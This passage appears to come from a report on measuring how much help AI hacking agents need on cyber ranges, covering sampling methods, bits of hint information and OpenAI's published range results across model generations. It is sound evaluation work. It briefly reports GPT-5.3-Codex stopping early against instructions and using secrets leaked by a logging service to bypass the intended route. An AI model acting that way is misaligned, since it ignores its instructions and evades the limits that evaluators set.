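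Højmark and colleagues had suggested a third approach, weighted ensemble sampling, which avoids these ratios because every action comes from the original agent. Suppose an evaluator starts 100 runs of the archive task, each with a weight of 1/100, and pauses them after a fixed number of actions. Five runs have the credential and 95 don't. The evaluator replaces the five with 50 copies that split their total weight of 0.05, so each copy gets 0.001. The evaluator also keeps a random 50 of the other 95 runs, which split the remaining 0.95, so each gets 0.019. All 100 then continue. If ten of the copies with the credential finish the task, they add 1% to the estimated success rate. If one run without the credential finishes by another route, it adds 1.9%.

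Here, milestones only determine which runs to copy, so an unexpected solution still counts, and a badly chosen milestone can make the estimate very noisy but doesn't bias it. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on a small model that wrote a toxic story about once in 80,000 attempts. With a good signal of progress, taken from the model's internal activity, the method needed about half as many samples as ordinary sampling for the same accuracy. When the unfinished stories were grouped at random instead, 91% of the estimates were zero.

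To use this method on a cyber range, an evaluator would have to copy the agent's conversation and every machine in the network at each pause, and would need a way to detect progress before the agent completes the hardest step. Agent A recovers the credential so rarely that 100 runs would probably all lack it at the first pause, leaving no successful run to copy.

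## How much information does a written hint contain?

Expert best-of-N converts the rank of each pick into bits, but a written hint has no rank, so the evaluator needs another way to measure how much information it contains. Some measures use only the text, while others also depend on the agent that reads it, because the same sentence can be enough for one agent to solve a task and useless to another.

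### Tokens and steps

A hint's length in tokens is a poor measure of how much it helps, though it is easy to count. On the archive task, the address of the internal service takes perhaps a dozen tokens and may save an agent an hour. A page of general advice on searching a network takes several hundred tokens, but it probably repeats what the model already knows.

In *Priced Guidance*, Wen, Ma and Liang (2026) measured how much guidance language models need to arrive at the main idea of a research paper they have never seen. Across 87 papers, the amount of guidance had almost no correlation (0.10 at most) with the length of the paper or of its summary.

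Counting the solution steps that the evaluator supplies comes closer to measuring help, but the count depends on how the evaluator divides the solution. In the archive task, a hint that supplies the credential covers one of five steps, or 20% of the solution. If the evaluator splits recovering the credential into finding the file, opening it and decoding its contents, the same hint covers three of seven steps, or 43%.

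Steps also differ in difficulty. *Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter* (2026) compares ways of giving hints on a combinatorics problem. The first half of the solution mostly covered routine steps that the model could do alone, so hints aimed at the steps where it got stuck worked better. Similarly, completing the first step of the archive task barely changes Agent A's success rate, while completing the second raises it about 2,000-fold.

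### Success against the share of a solution

The best data on partial solutions come from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems repeatedly and training strengthens whatever led to success. If every attempt fails, training has nothing to strengthen, so researchers often put the beginning of a solution in the prompt. Most of this work uses mathematics problems, because they come with worked solutions and their answers are easy to check.

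*Off-Context GRPO* (Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) gave a model the first 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the solutions to hard competition problems. Success rose from 9.1% with no solution text to 79.0% with the complete solution in the prompt, so the model still failed about a fifth of the time at that level. In the paper's training setup, the instructions change at the last level from completing a partial solution to rephrasing a full one, so part of the final rise may come from the easier instruction.

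For each problem, Agrawal and colleagues also recorded the shortest of these excerpts that produced at least one success in eight attempts. One success is enough for training, but this rule is too lenient for measuring minimum sufficient help, because a model with a 10% success rate has a 57% chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Staying in the Sweet Spot*, looked at individual problems. They took 100 problems and had a model write 100 answers to each at every hint length. Success usually stayed near zero until the hint reached the critical steps, then rose quickly and levelled off. They describe the curve as

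success = b + (1 − b) / (1 + e^(−k(h + μ))),

where h is the share of the solution shown, b is the chance of a lucky guess, k sets how steeply success rises, and μ reflects the model's ability relative to the problem's difficulty. This is the logit model for hint counts with a minimum added for guessing.

Li and colleagues used the curve to choose hint lengths during training. The model writes eight answers, the software fits the curve to the results, and the next eight answers use the hint length that the curve predicts will give 50% success. By the third and fourth rounds, average success was very close to 50%. An evaluator could use the same procedure to find the minimum sufficient help with far fewer attempts than testing every length would take. But an average of 50% doesn't guarantee 50% on each problem, and the method is less precise when a solution has only a few steps to reveal.

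The share of a solution revealed is still not a consistent unit of help, because half of the words can help more or less depending on which half the model sees. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of revealing the same solutions, either showing only the beginning or showing the whole solution with randomly chosen words hidden. Success rose steadily as fewer random words were hidden, but when only the beginning was shown, it changed little until most of the solution was visible.

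They removed the final answers first, because a model could otherwise copy them. An evaluator of hacking agents has to remove the flag from a worked solution for the same reason.

Other studies found that much shorter excerpts were enough. In *ADHint* (2025), the first 20% of a solution kept average success between 50% and 70% during training. This doesn't contradict van Adrichem and colleagues, because the models and problems differed, but it means that 20% of a solution doesn't provide a fixed amount of help. The mix of problems matters too. The *Kwai Keye-VL 1.5 Technical Report* (2025) describes a test on about 8,000 problems with four attempts each. Without hints, the model failed all four attempts on 25.56% of the problems and solved the rest at least once. An average over the whole set is therefore a poor measure of performance on the hard quarter.

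None of these studies tested hacking agents. Unlike the steps of a mathematical solution, the steps of an attack change the machines involved. An evaluator can either describe the first two steps of the archive task or carry them out, but an agent given only the description still has to execute them correctly.

### Naming one option among many

The information in a hint can be measured in bits, which don't depend on the hint's wording. In information theory, naming one of N equally likely options carries log2 N bits. If the credential is equally likely to be in any of 1,024 files, naming the right one carries 10 bits.

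The number of bits in a hint depends on how many options the agent still considers possible. Naming the right file out of 1,024 equally likely ones carries 10 bits, but only 9 if the agent already knows that half of them are irrelevant. Many hints, such as "the service trusts any request from the local network", don't come from a list. Their size in bits is partly a matter of judgement, because nobody can say how many other sentences the evaluator might have written instead.

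A fixed set of answers avoids this difficulty. *Re-Search* (2026) proves, for a questioning game, that T answers carry at most T × log2 |A| bits, where |A| is the number of possible answers to each question. Eight yes-or-no answers therefore carry at most 8 bits, even if each question depends on the earlier answers. They can also carry zero bits, if they only repeat what the agent already knows.

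Two models can also use the same amount of information differently. In *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026), a model has ten yes-or-no questions to identify one of 1,024 articles. A question that splits the remaining articles evenly yields one bit, but a question that applies to only a fifth of them yields 0.72 bits on average. Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol each received almost equal numbers of yes and no answers, which corresponds to about 10 bits per game. Kimi K3 won 82% of its games, while GPT-5.6 Sol won 72%.

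### Information gain

An evaluator can instead measure a hint by its effect on success. If an agent succeeds at rate p₀ without a hint and p₁ with it, the information gain is

log2(p₁/p₀).

A hint that doubles an agent's success rate gives that agent a gain of one bit, and one that multiplies the rate by eight gives three bits. A misleading hint that lowers the rate gives a negative gain. In Liu and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5's web score rose from 16.1% to 32.1% when it was given the list of pages, a gain of almost exactly one bit.

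The gain can be far smaller than the number of bits in the hint. Suppose the credential in the archive task is a random password of 12 letters and digits, which carries about 71 bits because each position has 62 possible characters. Agent A can search for the password instead of guessing it and recovers it in 1 of 2,000 attempts, so giving A the password is worth 11 bits. Agent B recovers it in 1 of 5 attempts, so the same password is worth 2.3 bits to B.

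Gains from successive hints add up. If one hint raises the success rate from 1% to 4% and a second raises it to 32%, the hints are worth 2 and 3 bits, or 5 bits together. The order of the hints may change how much each is worth, but it doesn't change the total.

Success can't exceed 100%, so no hint can be worth more than −log2 p₀ bits. An agent that succeeds half the time without a hint can gain at most one bit, while an agent that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts can gain almost ten. A small gain may therefore mean that the agent hardly needed the hint.

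If p₀ is zero, the gain is undefined because the formula divides by zero. An observed rate of zero causes the same problem even when the true rate is positive. Some evaluators might add half a success and half a failure to each set of results to get a finite number. Suppose an agent succeeds in 0 of 30 attempts without a hint and 15 of 30 with it. The adjusted gain is 5.0 bits. If the results are instead 0 of 300 and 150 of 300, the adjusted gain rises to 8.2 bits only because there were more attempts.

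A lower limit is safer. After 30 failures, the true unaided rate could be as high as 9.5%, as calculated earlier. If the rate with the hint is 50%, the gain is at least 2.4 bits, with no upper limit. A full calculation would also allow for error in the 50% figure.

In principle, an evaluator could estimate the missing unaided rate from hinted runs. Agrawal and colleagues weight each successful hinted run by its probability without the hint divided by its probability with the hint. They prove that these weights average p₀/p₁, so the information gain is −log2 of the average weight. For agent A and the credential, the average would be 1/2,000. The evaluator would need the model's token probabilities, and for a long hacking run the weights would vary as widely as in the importance sampling described earlier.

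The measured gain over several tasks depends on whether the evaluator averages the gains or the success rates. Suppose a hint raises success from 1% to 50% on one task and leaves it at 50% on another. The gains are 5.6 bits and zero, so the average gain is 2.8 bits. Average success rises from 25.5% to 50%, a gain of 1.0 bit. Averaging the gains gives each task equal weight, while the gain in average success depends mostly on tasks the agent could already do. If the evaluator leaves out tasks with no unaided successes, the average excludes the tasks on which hints may matter most.

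A small set of tasks also adds a lot of random error. In *H²R* (2026), a method for training models with hints, one type of hint raised accuracy on 46 mathematics problems by 15 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 26 points. The interval was calculated by resampling the 46 problems with replacement 10,000 times. Cyber benchmarks with 40 tasks have similar uncertainty.

### The guessing bound

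The number of bits in a hint can set a lower limit on unaided success, but only for an agent that guesses. Suppose a hint names one of 2^b equally likely options. Without the hint, the agent picks an option at random, treats it as true and carries on. It picks the right one with probability 2^−b and then succeeds at rate p₁. Wrong guesses may sometimes lead to success as well, so

p₀ ≥ p₁ × 2^−b.

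If this agent succeeds 50% of the time with a 10-bit hint, its success rate without the hint must be at least 0.5/1,024, or 1 in 2,048. Rearranging the inequality gives log2(p₁/p₀) ≤ b, so for this agent the information gain can't exceed the number of bits in the hint.

Real agents often don't guess in this way. In Bakker and Hastings' test, GPT-4o didn't guess the level number it needed, although there were only 33 levels (about 5 bits) and an agent guessing at random would soon have found it. An agent may also not know the options, or may abandon a correct guess after the first error message because nobody has confirmed it. Its unaided rate can then be far below the limit.

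A hint can contain far more information than the help it gives. Naming the right file among 1,024 provides 10 bits, but an agent that writes a short program to check every file will find the right one anyway, so the hint is almost no help. The gap was smaller in Zhang and colleagues' tests, where the hint named a weakness class. There are fewer than 1,000 classes, so the hint contained less than 10 bits, and it raised the agents' combined successes from 12 to 23, a gain of 0.9 bits.

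Wen and colleagues designed a procedure in which the bound always holds. The model writes its own multiple-choice questions and gives a probability to every possible answer. A second model, which is given the target paper, picks the answers. An answer to which the first model gave probability p counts as −log2 p bits. One question in their illustration is about the paper's field. The first model gives computer vision a probability of 30%, so that answer counts as 1.74 bits. After three answers totaling 7.38 bits, the model produces the paper's idea.

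In the unaided version, the same model draws its answers at random from its own probabilities. It picks the answers from a successful guided run with probability 2^−K, where K is their total information content in bits, and then reasons exactly as it did in that run. K also includes extra bits if the judge accepts the final idea only some of the time. The unaided success rate is therefore at least the average of 2^−K over guided runs, with failed runs counted as zero. Of the two ways to average several runs described earlier, averaging the probabilities gives the tighter bound, while averaging the bits gives a valid but looser one.

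This procedure resembles expert best-of-N, but the information counted for each answer comes from the model's stated probability instead of a fixed formula based on rank. The total also goes up if the guide returns to an earlier question and tries another path, because otherwise the guide could search for a path with a low total and report only that one.

Claude Fable 5.1 needed the least hint information of the five models on the 87 papers, with a median of 69.9 bits, which guarantees only that its unaided success rate is at least about 1 in 10^21. Wen and colleagues warn against treating such a number as the threshold at which a model can work alone, since a model can have good ideas of its own without being likely to produce one particular idea. Similarly, when a hacking agent could take many routes to the flag, the bound covers only the route in the hints, and the agent may be much more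 likely to find another.

Medians were also more stable than results on single papers. Two runs of Claude Opus 5 on 40 development papers had medians of 45.0 and 46.4 bits, although the bit counts for individual papers were only moderately correlated between runs. An evaluator measuring help on a single cyber range would have to repeat the measurement several times.

### Usable information

In information theory, the amount of information in a message doesn't depend on whether the receiver can work out what follows from it. Suppose an evaluator gives an agent a password's hash, a scrambled value that many systems store instead of the password. Anyone with unlimited computing power could use the hash to identify the password, but an agent that can't do so gains almost nothing. Usable information includes only what a particular model, or a defined class of models, can use.

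One way to measure it is to compare the probability that the model gives to a correct solution with and without the hint:

usable information = log2 P(solution | task and hint) − log2 P(solution | task).

If "solution" means any successful run, this is the same as information gain. If it means one specific written solution, the result is finite even when the agent never succeeds, because the model gives every text some probability. But the result depends on that solution's wording. Wen and colleagues found that GLM 5.3, a model with downloadable weights, needed a median of 1,147 bits to reproduce the exact text of a paper's summary and 102 bits to arrive at its main idea.

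*StreamDuo* (2026) applies the comparison to a model that commentates on video games and can ask another agent for facts. The software computes the probability of a human commentator's line with and without the answer to a question. The difference is small if the model already knew the fact or if no fact would have helped, as with a remark about tactics. Only the remaining moments become training examples of when to ask.

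A low score with a detailed hint may mean that the agent can't use the hint, rather than that the hint contains too little information. Van Adrichem and colleagues gave a family of models worked solutions to grade-school mathematics problems, with only the final answers removed. Models trained with less than 10^22 arithmetic operations solved at most 12% of the problems even with these solutions. The largest model, trained with ten times that amount, solved 25.9% with no hint.

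### What Excess Description Length measures

Training is another way to give a model information. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of how many bits of what a model learns from training examples also help it with new examples. The measure is meant to distinguish training that brings out an ability the model already has from training that teaches a new one. The model may score zero before training in either case, but someone with few resources could bring out an existing ability much more easily than teach a new one.

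The calculation has three steps:

1. Before the model trains on each example, record how many bits it needs to predict the correct answer, −log2 p.
2. Add these numbers over all n examples.
3. After training, measure the average number of bits the model needs on new examples, multiply it by n and subtract the result.

Suppose a model trains on five examples and needs 8, 5, 3, 2 and 2 bits to predict their answers, a total of 20. After training, it needs 1.5 bits for each new example. The Excess Description Length is 20 − 5 × 1.5 = 12.5 bits. If the answers were random choices among four options, the model would need about 2 bits per answer during and after training, so the result would be about zero however long it trained. Donoway and colleagues prove that the measure is never negative on average if training steps don't, on average, make the model worse at new examples.

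They also point out that one short answer can remove a lot of uncertainty. Suppose a model assigns equal probability to 1,024 rules, and only one of them predicts "yes" for a certain example. If the answer is "yes", it identifies the right rule and provides 10 bits. That outcome is rare by the model's own estimate, and a yes-or-no answer provides at most one bit on average. The same reasoning applies to feedback during a hacking test. If an agent tries a file that it gives a 1-in-1,024 chance of being correct, a one-word confirmation provides 10 bits.

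For hints, a generic hint like Wan's can also serve as a control, in the same way as random answers. Excess Description Length also depends on the training method, and a hint's information gain can depend on the agent's software.

Excess Description Length values can't be applied directly to hints. They measure a lasting change in the model, averaged over new examples of the same kind, whereas a hint usually concerns one task and its effect disappears when the evaluator resets the agent. A model that memorised the password in the archive task would gain almost nothing by this measure, because the password is useless on other tasks. The theory also covers only training on examples with correct answers, and it measures how well a model predicts those answers, not whether it can complete a long attack. Nobody has shown that a model that needs few bits of training also needs few bits of hints.

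### Effort saved

The number of attempts a hint saves is easier to explain than bits to someone who has to decide whether a model is dangerous. If each attempt succeeds with probability p₀ without the hint and p₁ with it, the first success takes 1/p₀ or 1/p₁ attempts on average, so the hint saves 1/p₀ − 1/p₁ attempts. Each bit of information gain halves the expected number of attempts.

The table applies this to the archive task, with one try per step.

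| Help given | Gain, agent A | Gain, agent B | Expected attempts, A | Expected attempts, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 3,048 | 3,125 |
| Location of the service | 0.2 bits | 2.3 bits | 2,743 | 625 |
| Credential | 11.0 bits | 2.3 bits | 1.5 | 625 |
| Location and credential | 11.1 bits | 4.6 bits | 1.4 | 125 |

The credential reduces the expected number of attempts by about 3,050 for agent A and 2,500 for agent B. These reductions look similar because both agents start with very low success rates, but with the credential A needs only one or two attempts, while B still needs hundreds. An evaluator should therefore report the expected attempts before and after the hint, not just the difference.

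An unlucky agent can also need many more attempts than the average. *QuestA* (2025), which describes a method for training with partial solutions, proves that 10/p attempts, where p is the success rate per attempt, are enough to succeed at least once with more than 99% probability. At a 10% success rate, that is 100 attempts, ten times the average. If an agent never succeeds without the hint, the data give only a lower limit on the number of attempts saved, as they do for the information gain.

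The attempts a hint saves are easy to convert into money. At the prices van Adrichem and colleagues use, one attempt at the AI Security Institute's cyber ranges costs about $3,000 to $5,000 if the model uses its full 100 million tokens. A hint that raises success from 10% to 20% would cut the average number of attempts needed from ten to five, saving $15,000 to $25,000 if every attempt used all its tokens. Prices change quickly, so token counts will stay comparable for longer.

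A hint can also be measured by the time an expert would need to find the information in it. This measure doesn't depend on the agent, so a given hint counts as the same amount of help for every agent. It counts the time to discover the information, not to write it down, since someone who already knows a password can type it in seconds.

Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, used solving times from a March 2025 CTF competition with more than 8,000 human teams. For each challenge, the organiser calculated the median time between a participant first opening it and submitting the flag. Petrov and Volkov estimated that the AI agents of the time could solve about half of the challenges that took a median participant an hour.

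These times cover whole challenges, but an evaluator measuring a hint's value needs the time for one part, which timestamps at milestones would provide. In the archive task, the value of the credential would be the time between finding the service and recovering the credential. The times also include hours when participants slept or worked on something else, and the median describes only those who solved the challenge. Petrov and Volkov found that their estimate changed with the skill of the teams they counted as experts, although it stayed within the same order of magnitude.

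Measuring a hint by expert time saved can also give a different result from measuring it by attempts saved. If an expert needs an hour to find the service, a hint that gives its location counts as an hour of help for both agents, but it reduces agent A's expected attempts by 10% and agent B's by 80%.

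## Does measured help separate agents that all fail alone?

When every agent in a test scores zero, success rates can't rank them. A measure of help can, if it meets three requirements:

1. It gives different values to agents that all score zero alone.
2. An agent that needs less help than another on one task usually needs less on other tasks too.
3. The differences between agents are larger than those chance produces when an evaluator tests the same agent twice.

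Expert bits meet the first requirement, because the totals differed among three models that completed none of Google's ten challenges. Those totals don't convert into success rates, however. OpenAI's cyber ranges allow a fuller check, because the company has tested a series of models on them since April 2025, at first with several amounts of help.

### Too little help and too much

OpenAI introduced the ranges in its system card for o3 and o4-mini, the safety report it published with those models. One was the online retailer described earlier, and the other was a smaller network of two machines, where the agent had to find a password, log in to the second machine and gain full control of it. OpenAI ran each model under three conditions, 30 times each on the retailer range and 16 times each on the small one. The table shows which of the five models solved each range.

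| Help given | Online retailer | Small range |
|---|---|---|
| Goal and login key only | None | None |
| Rough plan | None | None |
| Partial solution code | o3, o4-mini | o1, o3-mini, o3, o4-mini |

The solution code separated models that had all scored zero. On the retailer range, o3 and o4-mini fairly reliably used it to finish, while the older models didn't always read it properly. The order was also the same on both ranges, since no older model solved a range that o3 or o4-mini failed.

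The rough plan led to no solves, but it helped o3 and o4-mini pass many more milestones. It listed the parts of the network that mattered and the approximate order in which to attack them. Both models then got stuck at the same step, making the web server run their own commands.

In July 2025, OpenAI repeated the test with ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and operate a computer. ChatGPT agent, o3 and o4-mini all failed both ranges with the goal alone and with the plan, and all solved both with high accuracy when they had the code. Milestones on the retailer range didn't separate them either, because with the plan all three reliably found the login page and the credentials, then stopped at the step that had blocked o3 and o4-mini in April.

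OpenAI concluded that the three models differed little in ability, and their similar CTF scores support that. But the test could easily have missed a real difference, because every model scored zero with the plan and close to the maximum with the code. If one agent's odds of success were always 2.7 times another's, an evaluator would see the results in the table after 30 runs of each.

| Help given | Weaker agent | Stronger agent | Expected successes |
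|---|---|---|---|
| Too little | 1% | 2.7% | 0.3 and 0.8 |
| About right | 38% | 62% | 11 and 19 |
| Too much | 95% | 98% | 28.5 and 29.4 |

The evaluator has a reasonable chance of seeing the difference only in the middle condition, and even there the difference is just twice as large as random variation typically produces. OpenAI had no such condition for its newest models. It could have created one by getting the agent past the step where all three stopped and leaving the rest of the attack to it.

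### Two models that the plan separated

By August 2025, the solution-code condition had become too easy to be informative. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) drops it, keeps the other two conditions, and expands the set from two ranges to five, with 30 runs per condition on each range.

Without help, gpt-5-thinking solved none of the five. The smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini solved only the two-machine range, in 2 of 30 runs. The plan widened the gap between them:

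| Range | gpt-5-thinking with plan | gpt-5-thinking-mini with plan |
|---|---|---|
| Two-machine range | Infrequently | Consistently |
| Cloud credentials | Infrequently | A few times |
| Restricted communication | Never | A few times |
| Shared files | Never | Never |
| Online retailer | Never | Solved, the first model to do so |

On the retailer range, both models scored zero alone and only one scored above zero with the plan, which is the kind of separation needed to meet the first requirement. The order was also consistent, with gpt-5-thinking-mini clearly ahead on three ranges and clearly behind on none. But three ranges is a small sample. If the two models were equally good and one came out ahead on each range at random, the same model would be ahead on all three a quarter of the time.

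The strength of the evidence from a gap on a single range depends on the number of successes behind it. Suppose two agents have the same true success rate, get 30 runs each, and succeed three times in total. One of them will have all three successes 24% of the time, so a 3 to 0 result is weak evidence of a difference. With six successes in total, one agent will have all six only 2% of the time, so a 6 to 0 result is good evidence.

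ChatGPT agent's results on the two-machine range show this noise. The agent solved the range in none of 16 unaided runs in July and in 1 of 30 in August. If its true success rate was 1 in 30, it had a 58% chance of failing all 16 July runs, so the change from "unsolved" to "solved" probably reflects the larger number of runs.

The published scores also make the effect of the plan hard to see, because OpenAI used pass@12 for unaided runs and pass@1 for runs with the plan. Two successes in 30 runs give a pass@1 of 7% but a pass@12 of 65%. If gpt-5-thinking-mini had solved the two-machine range in 15 of 30 runs with the plan, its score with help would have been 50%, which looks worse than 65% even though the model would have succeeded more than seven times as often. Readers have to convert nonzero scores to the same k before comparing them.

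It is also unclear what ability the plan measured. The two GPT-5 models had similar CTF scores, and OpenAI thinks their range results probably differed because gpt-5-thinking typically made shorter runs. The smaller model may therefore have been more persistent rather than better at hacking. An evaluator could check by making both models work for the same length of time. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models for their developers, did something similar with the later GPT-5.3-Codex. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), that model often gave up early or stopped to ask for hints, contrary to its instructions, and Irregular then restarted it from where it had stopped. A restart, like any extra computing budget, doesn't count as help.

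### From hints to unaided success

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* (September 2025) reported that GPT-5-Codex did significantly better on the ranges, but gave no figures or help conditions. Two months later, OpenAI changed the scoring so that a model passed a range if it succeeded at least once in 16 runs. The results also no longer included a condition in which the model was given a plan. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed the retailer range under this rule, while GPT-5, GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1 failed it.

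The table follows the retailer range through the series.

| Date | Newest model tested | Ranges in the set | Help conditions reported | Least help that solved the retailer range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | o3 and o4-mini | 2 | None, plan, code | Code |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | 2 | None, plan, code | Code |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 5 | None, plan | Plan |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 9 | None | None |
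| December 2025 | GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 | None | None |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | 15 | None | None |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 15 | None | None |

Over seven months, models went from needing code to solve this range, to needing only a plan, to needing no help. The shared-files range didn't follow this pattern. Neither GPT-5 model could solve it even with a plan, yet OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) lists GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as having passed it as well. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max therefore solved both ranges alone, although its predecessors had seemed much closer to solving one than the other.

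Part of the progress also came from longer runs. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could use up to ten context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once), and OpenAI names this as one of the main reasons for its better results. An agent that can search for longer may find on its own what it would otherwise have needed from a plan, so it can need less help even if its skill at each step stays the same.

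OpenAI gave help again on only one range, and in a more targeted form. The range, added in February 2026, requires the agent to notice that a server is running a modified program, find a copy, work out how the program operates and attack the server. Earlier models solved it only when OpenAI gave them the memory addresses that the attack needed, while GPT-5.3-Codex solved it without them. The earlier models had all failed alone, but their success with the addresses showed that they could do the rest of the task, which located the obstacle more precisely than a rough plan could have.

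It would be unreasonable to expect measured help to put the models in a perfectly stable order, because unaided success doesn't either. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed two ranges that GPT-5.2-Codex failed, while GPT-5.2-Codex passed one that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max failed, by a route OpenAI hadn't intended. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.4 Thinking failed a range that the earlier GPT-5.3-Codex had passed. The scoring rule makes such reversals likely. An agent with a 5% success rate per run has a 56% chance of passing a range when it gets 16 runs, so two such agents would get different results about half the time.

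By April 2026, scores on the set were close to the maximum. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 passed 14 of 15 ranges, and the card for its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, no longer lists the set among its cyber tests.

The series meets the first requirement at some points but provides little evidence on the other two. The plan and the code each separated some models that had failed alone, but only for a few months. The set never had more than five ranges while OpenAI was reporting help, and three help levels can only sort agents into a few groups, so the measure was a rough ranking rather than a continuous scale. Help can produce a much wider spread, as in Zhang and colleagues' tests, where agents differed most when they were told more.

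### Partial scores without help

An evaluator may be able to separate unaided agents by giving credit for partial progress, as Al-Kaswan and colleagues did with the checkpoints in their benchmark, DeepRed. These scores take little extra work because they come from runs the evaluator has to make anyway.

ExploitBench has a finer scale. According to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol card, it contains 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. For each flaw, the grading software checks for 16 capabilities in five tiers. The capabilities range from reaching the faulty code and making it misbehave, through increasing control over the program's memory, to running code of the attacker's choice. That makes 656 checks, so two models that never complete an attack can still get quite different scores. The later capabilities generally build on the earlier ones, though,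 so the 656 results contain less information than 656 independent tests would.

The scoring also hides some differences in reliability. Each model makes five runs per flaw and gets credit for a capability if it succeeds in at least one run. A model that demonstrates a capability in 20% of its runs gets credit 67% of the time, compared with 100% for a model that never fails. Averaging over runs would have given the two models 20% and 100%.

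ExploitBench also gives every model the same large amount of information, including a description of the flaw and the developers' fix, so the score measures progress at one help level. ExploitGym, another benchmark in the card, also supplies an input that triggers the flaw, but gives credit only for a complete attack. A model that is poor at triggering flaws but good at exploiting them should do relatively better on ExploitGym. To measure that difference properly, an evaluator would have to test models with and without the triggering input, using the same flaws and scoring.

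Steps completed on the UK AI Security Institute's ranges work like milestones. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 succeeded on The Last Ones in 2 of 10 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 7. Neither OpenAI model succeeded on Doing Life, a 23-step range of similar difficulty with better defences, but GPT-5.6 Sol reached step 21 in 3 of 10 runs and GPT-5.5 in 1.

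The step count gives different values to two models that both scored zero on Doing Life, and it ranks them in the same order as The Last Ones does. But the difference on Doing Life could easily be due to chance. If two equally good agents reached step 21 four times between them, the split would be at least as uneven as 3 to 1 in 58% of tests. Even on The Last Ones, equally good agents would show a gap at least as large as 7 successes to 2 in 7% of tests. Comparing the average number of steps over all runs would use more of the data and wouldn't require the evaluator to choose one step as the threshold.

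### Testing the skills separately

Another way to avoid the floor is to test each skill in its own short task. Irregular does this with its atomic challenges, which cover network attacks, finding and exploiting flaws, and evading detection. It also runs CyScenarioBench, a set of 11 long scenarios that require an agent to plan and connect many stages. The table combines the results OpenAI published for six models.

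| Model | Network attacks | Finding and exploiting flaws | Evasion | Long scenarios solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 100% | 80% | 53% | 1 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 68% | 75% | 52% | 0 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 72% | 53% | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 88% | 73% | 48% | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 92% | 54% | 7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98% | 91% | 56% | 7 |

GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex both scored zero on the long scenarios. On the short tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 18 points higher on network attacks but 3 points lower on finding and exploiting flaws. Test conditions may explain part of the 18-point gap, since GPT-5.2-Codex had scored 79% on network attacks in an earlier test by Irregular.

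Scores on short tasks were also a poor guide to the long ones. GPT-5.2 Thinking did better than GPT-5.4 Thinking in all three categories but solved only one long scenario, while GPT-5.4 Thinking solved five. Differences in the setup and the choice of challenges could explain some of this, but probably not all of it. Short tasks don't test two abilities that Irregular's *Model Evaluation* found lacking in GPT-5.3-Codex: keeping its reasoning coherent over several stages and adapting when an early assumption turned out to be wrong.

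Scores can also hit a ceiling. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.5 solved every atomic challenge at least once, and GPT-5.6 Sol did the same on the 22 it attempted. Results on these short tasks therefore do little to explain why each model failed four of the 11 long scenarios.

### What help reveals and what it costs

The institute's Cooling Tower range simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that no model had yet solved it, and that GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview both failed in the ordinary computer network that leads to the control system. Their partial scores therefore don't show whether either could attack the control system itself. More runs wouldn't help as long as the models kept stopping at the same place, but an evaluator who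 completed the network steps for them could find out in a few runs.

Similarly, OpenAI's plan helped o3, o4-mini and ChatGPT agent get to a step they had rarely reached alone, which exposed a shared weakness. The memory addresses helped more, getting earlier models past their obstacle and all the way to the goal. Neither result would have appeared in a count of unaided milestones.

Help can also correct some mistakes in milestone scores. Without help, ChatGPT agent found the web server's username more often than other models did, but OpenAI thinks it probably guessed the name instead of getting it from the server that stored it, in which case the milestone overstated its progress. On the small range, o4-mini reached every recorded milestone without help and still failed, because the last and hardest step came after them. Starting an agent with the username and password already supplied would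 avoid giving it credit for a guessed username and show whether it could do the remaining work.

Measuring help requires more runs and more preparation. In August 2025, OpenAI needed 150 unaided runs for each model, and the plan doubled that to 300. Each additional help condition would have required another 240 runs on the 15 ranges that GPT-5.5 was tested on. At the prices given earlier, ten runs with help on one of the institute's ranges could cost up to $50,000.

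Someone who knows the solution also has to write the help, check that it works and replace it when models outgrow it, which happened to OpenAI's solution code after four months. Help that describes one route may also be useless to an agent that has found another. GPT-5.3-Codex twice discovered that a logging service exposed secrets OpenAI hadn't meant it to find, and used them to get around the intended attack. A hint about the intended weakness would have been of little use to it.

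It therefore makes sense to record partial progress in every run, since this takes almost no extra effort, and to add help only when the agents stop at the same step.

### Where leading models still scored zero in 2026

Several tests from 2026 left strong models at zero:

- GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5 all failed OpenAI's range in which the agent has to forge a trusted certificate and redirect network traffic.
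- GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol never completed Doing Life.
- GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview failed Cooling Tower.
- GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved none of the hardest challenges in Irregular's FrontierCyber, which asks for previously unknown flaws in current software and hardware.

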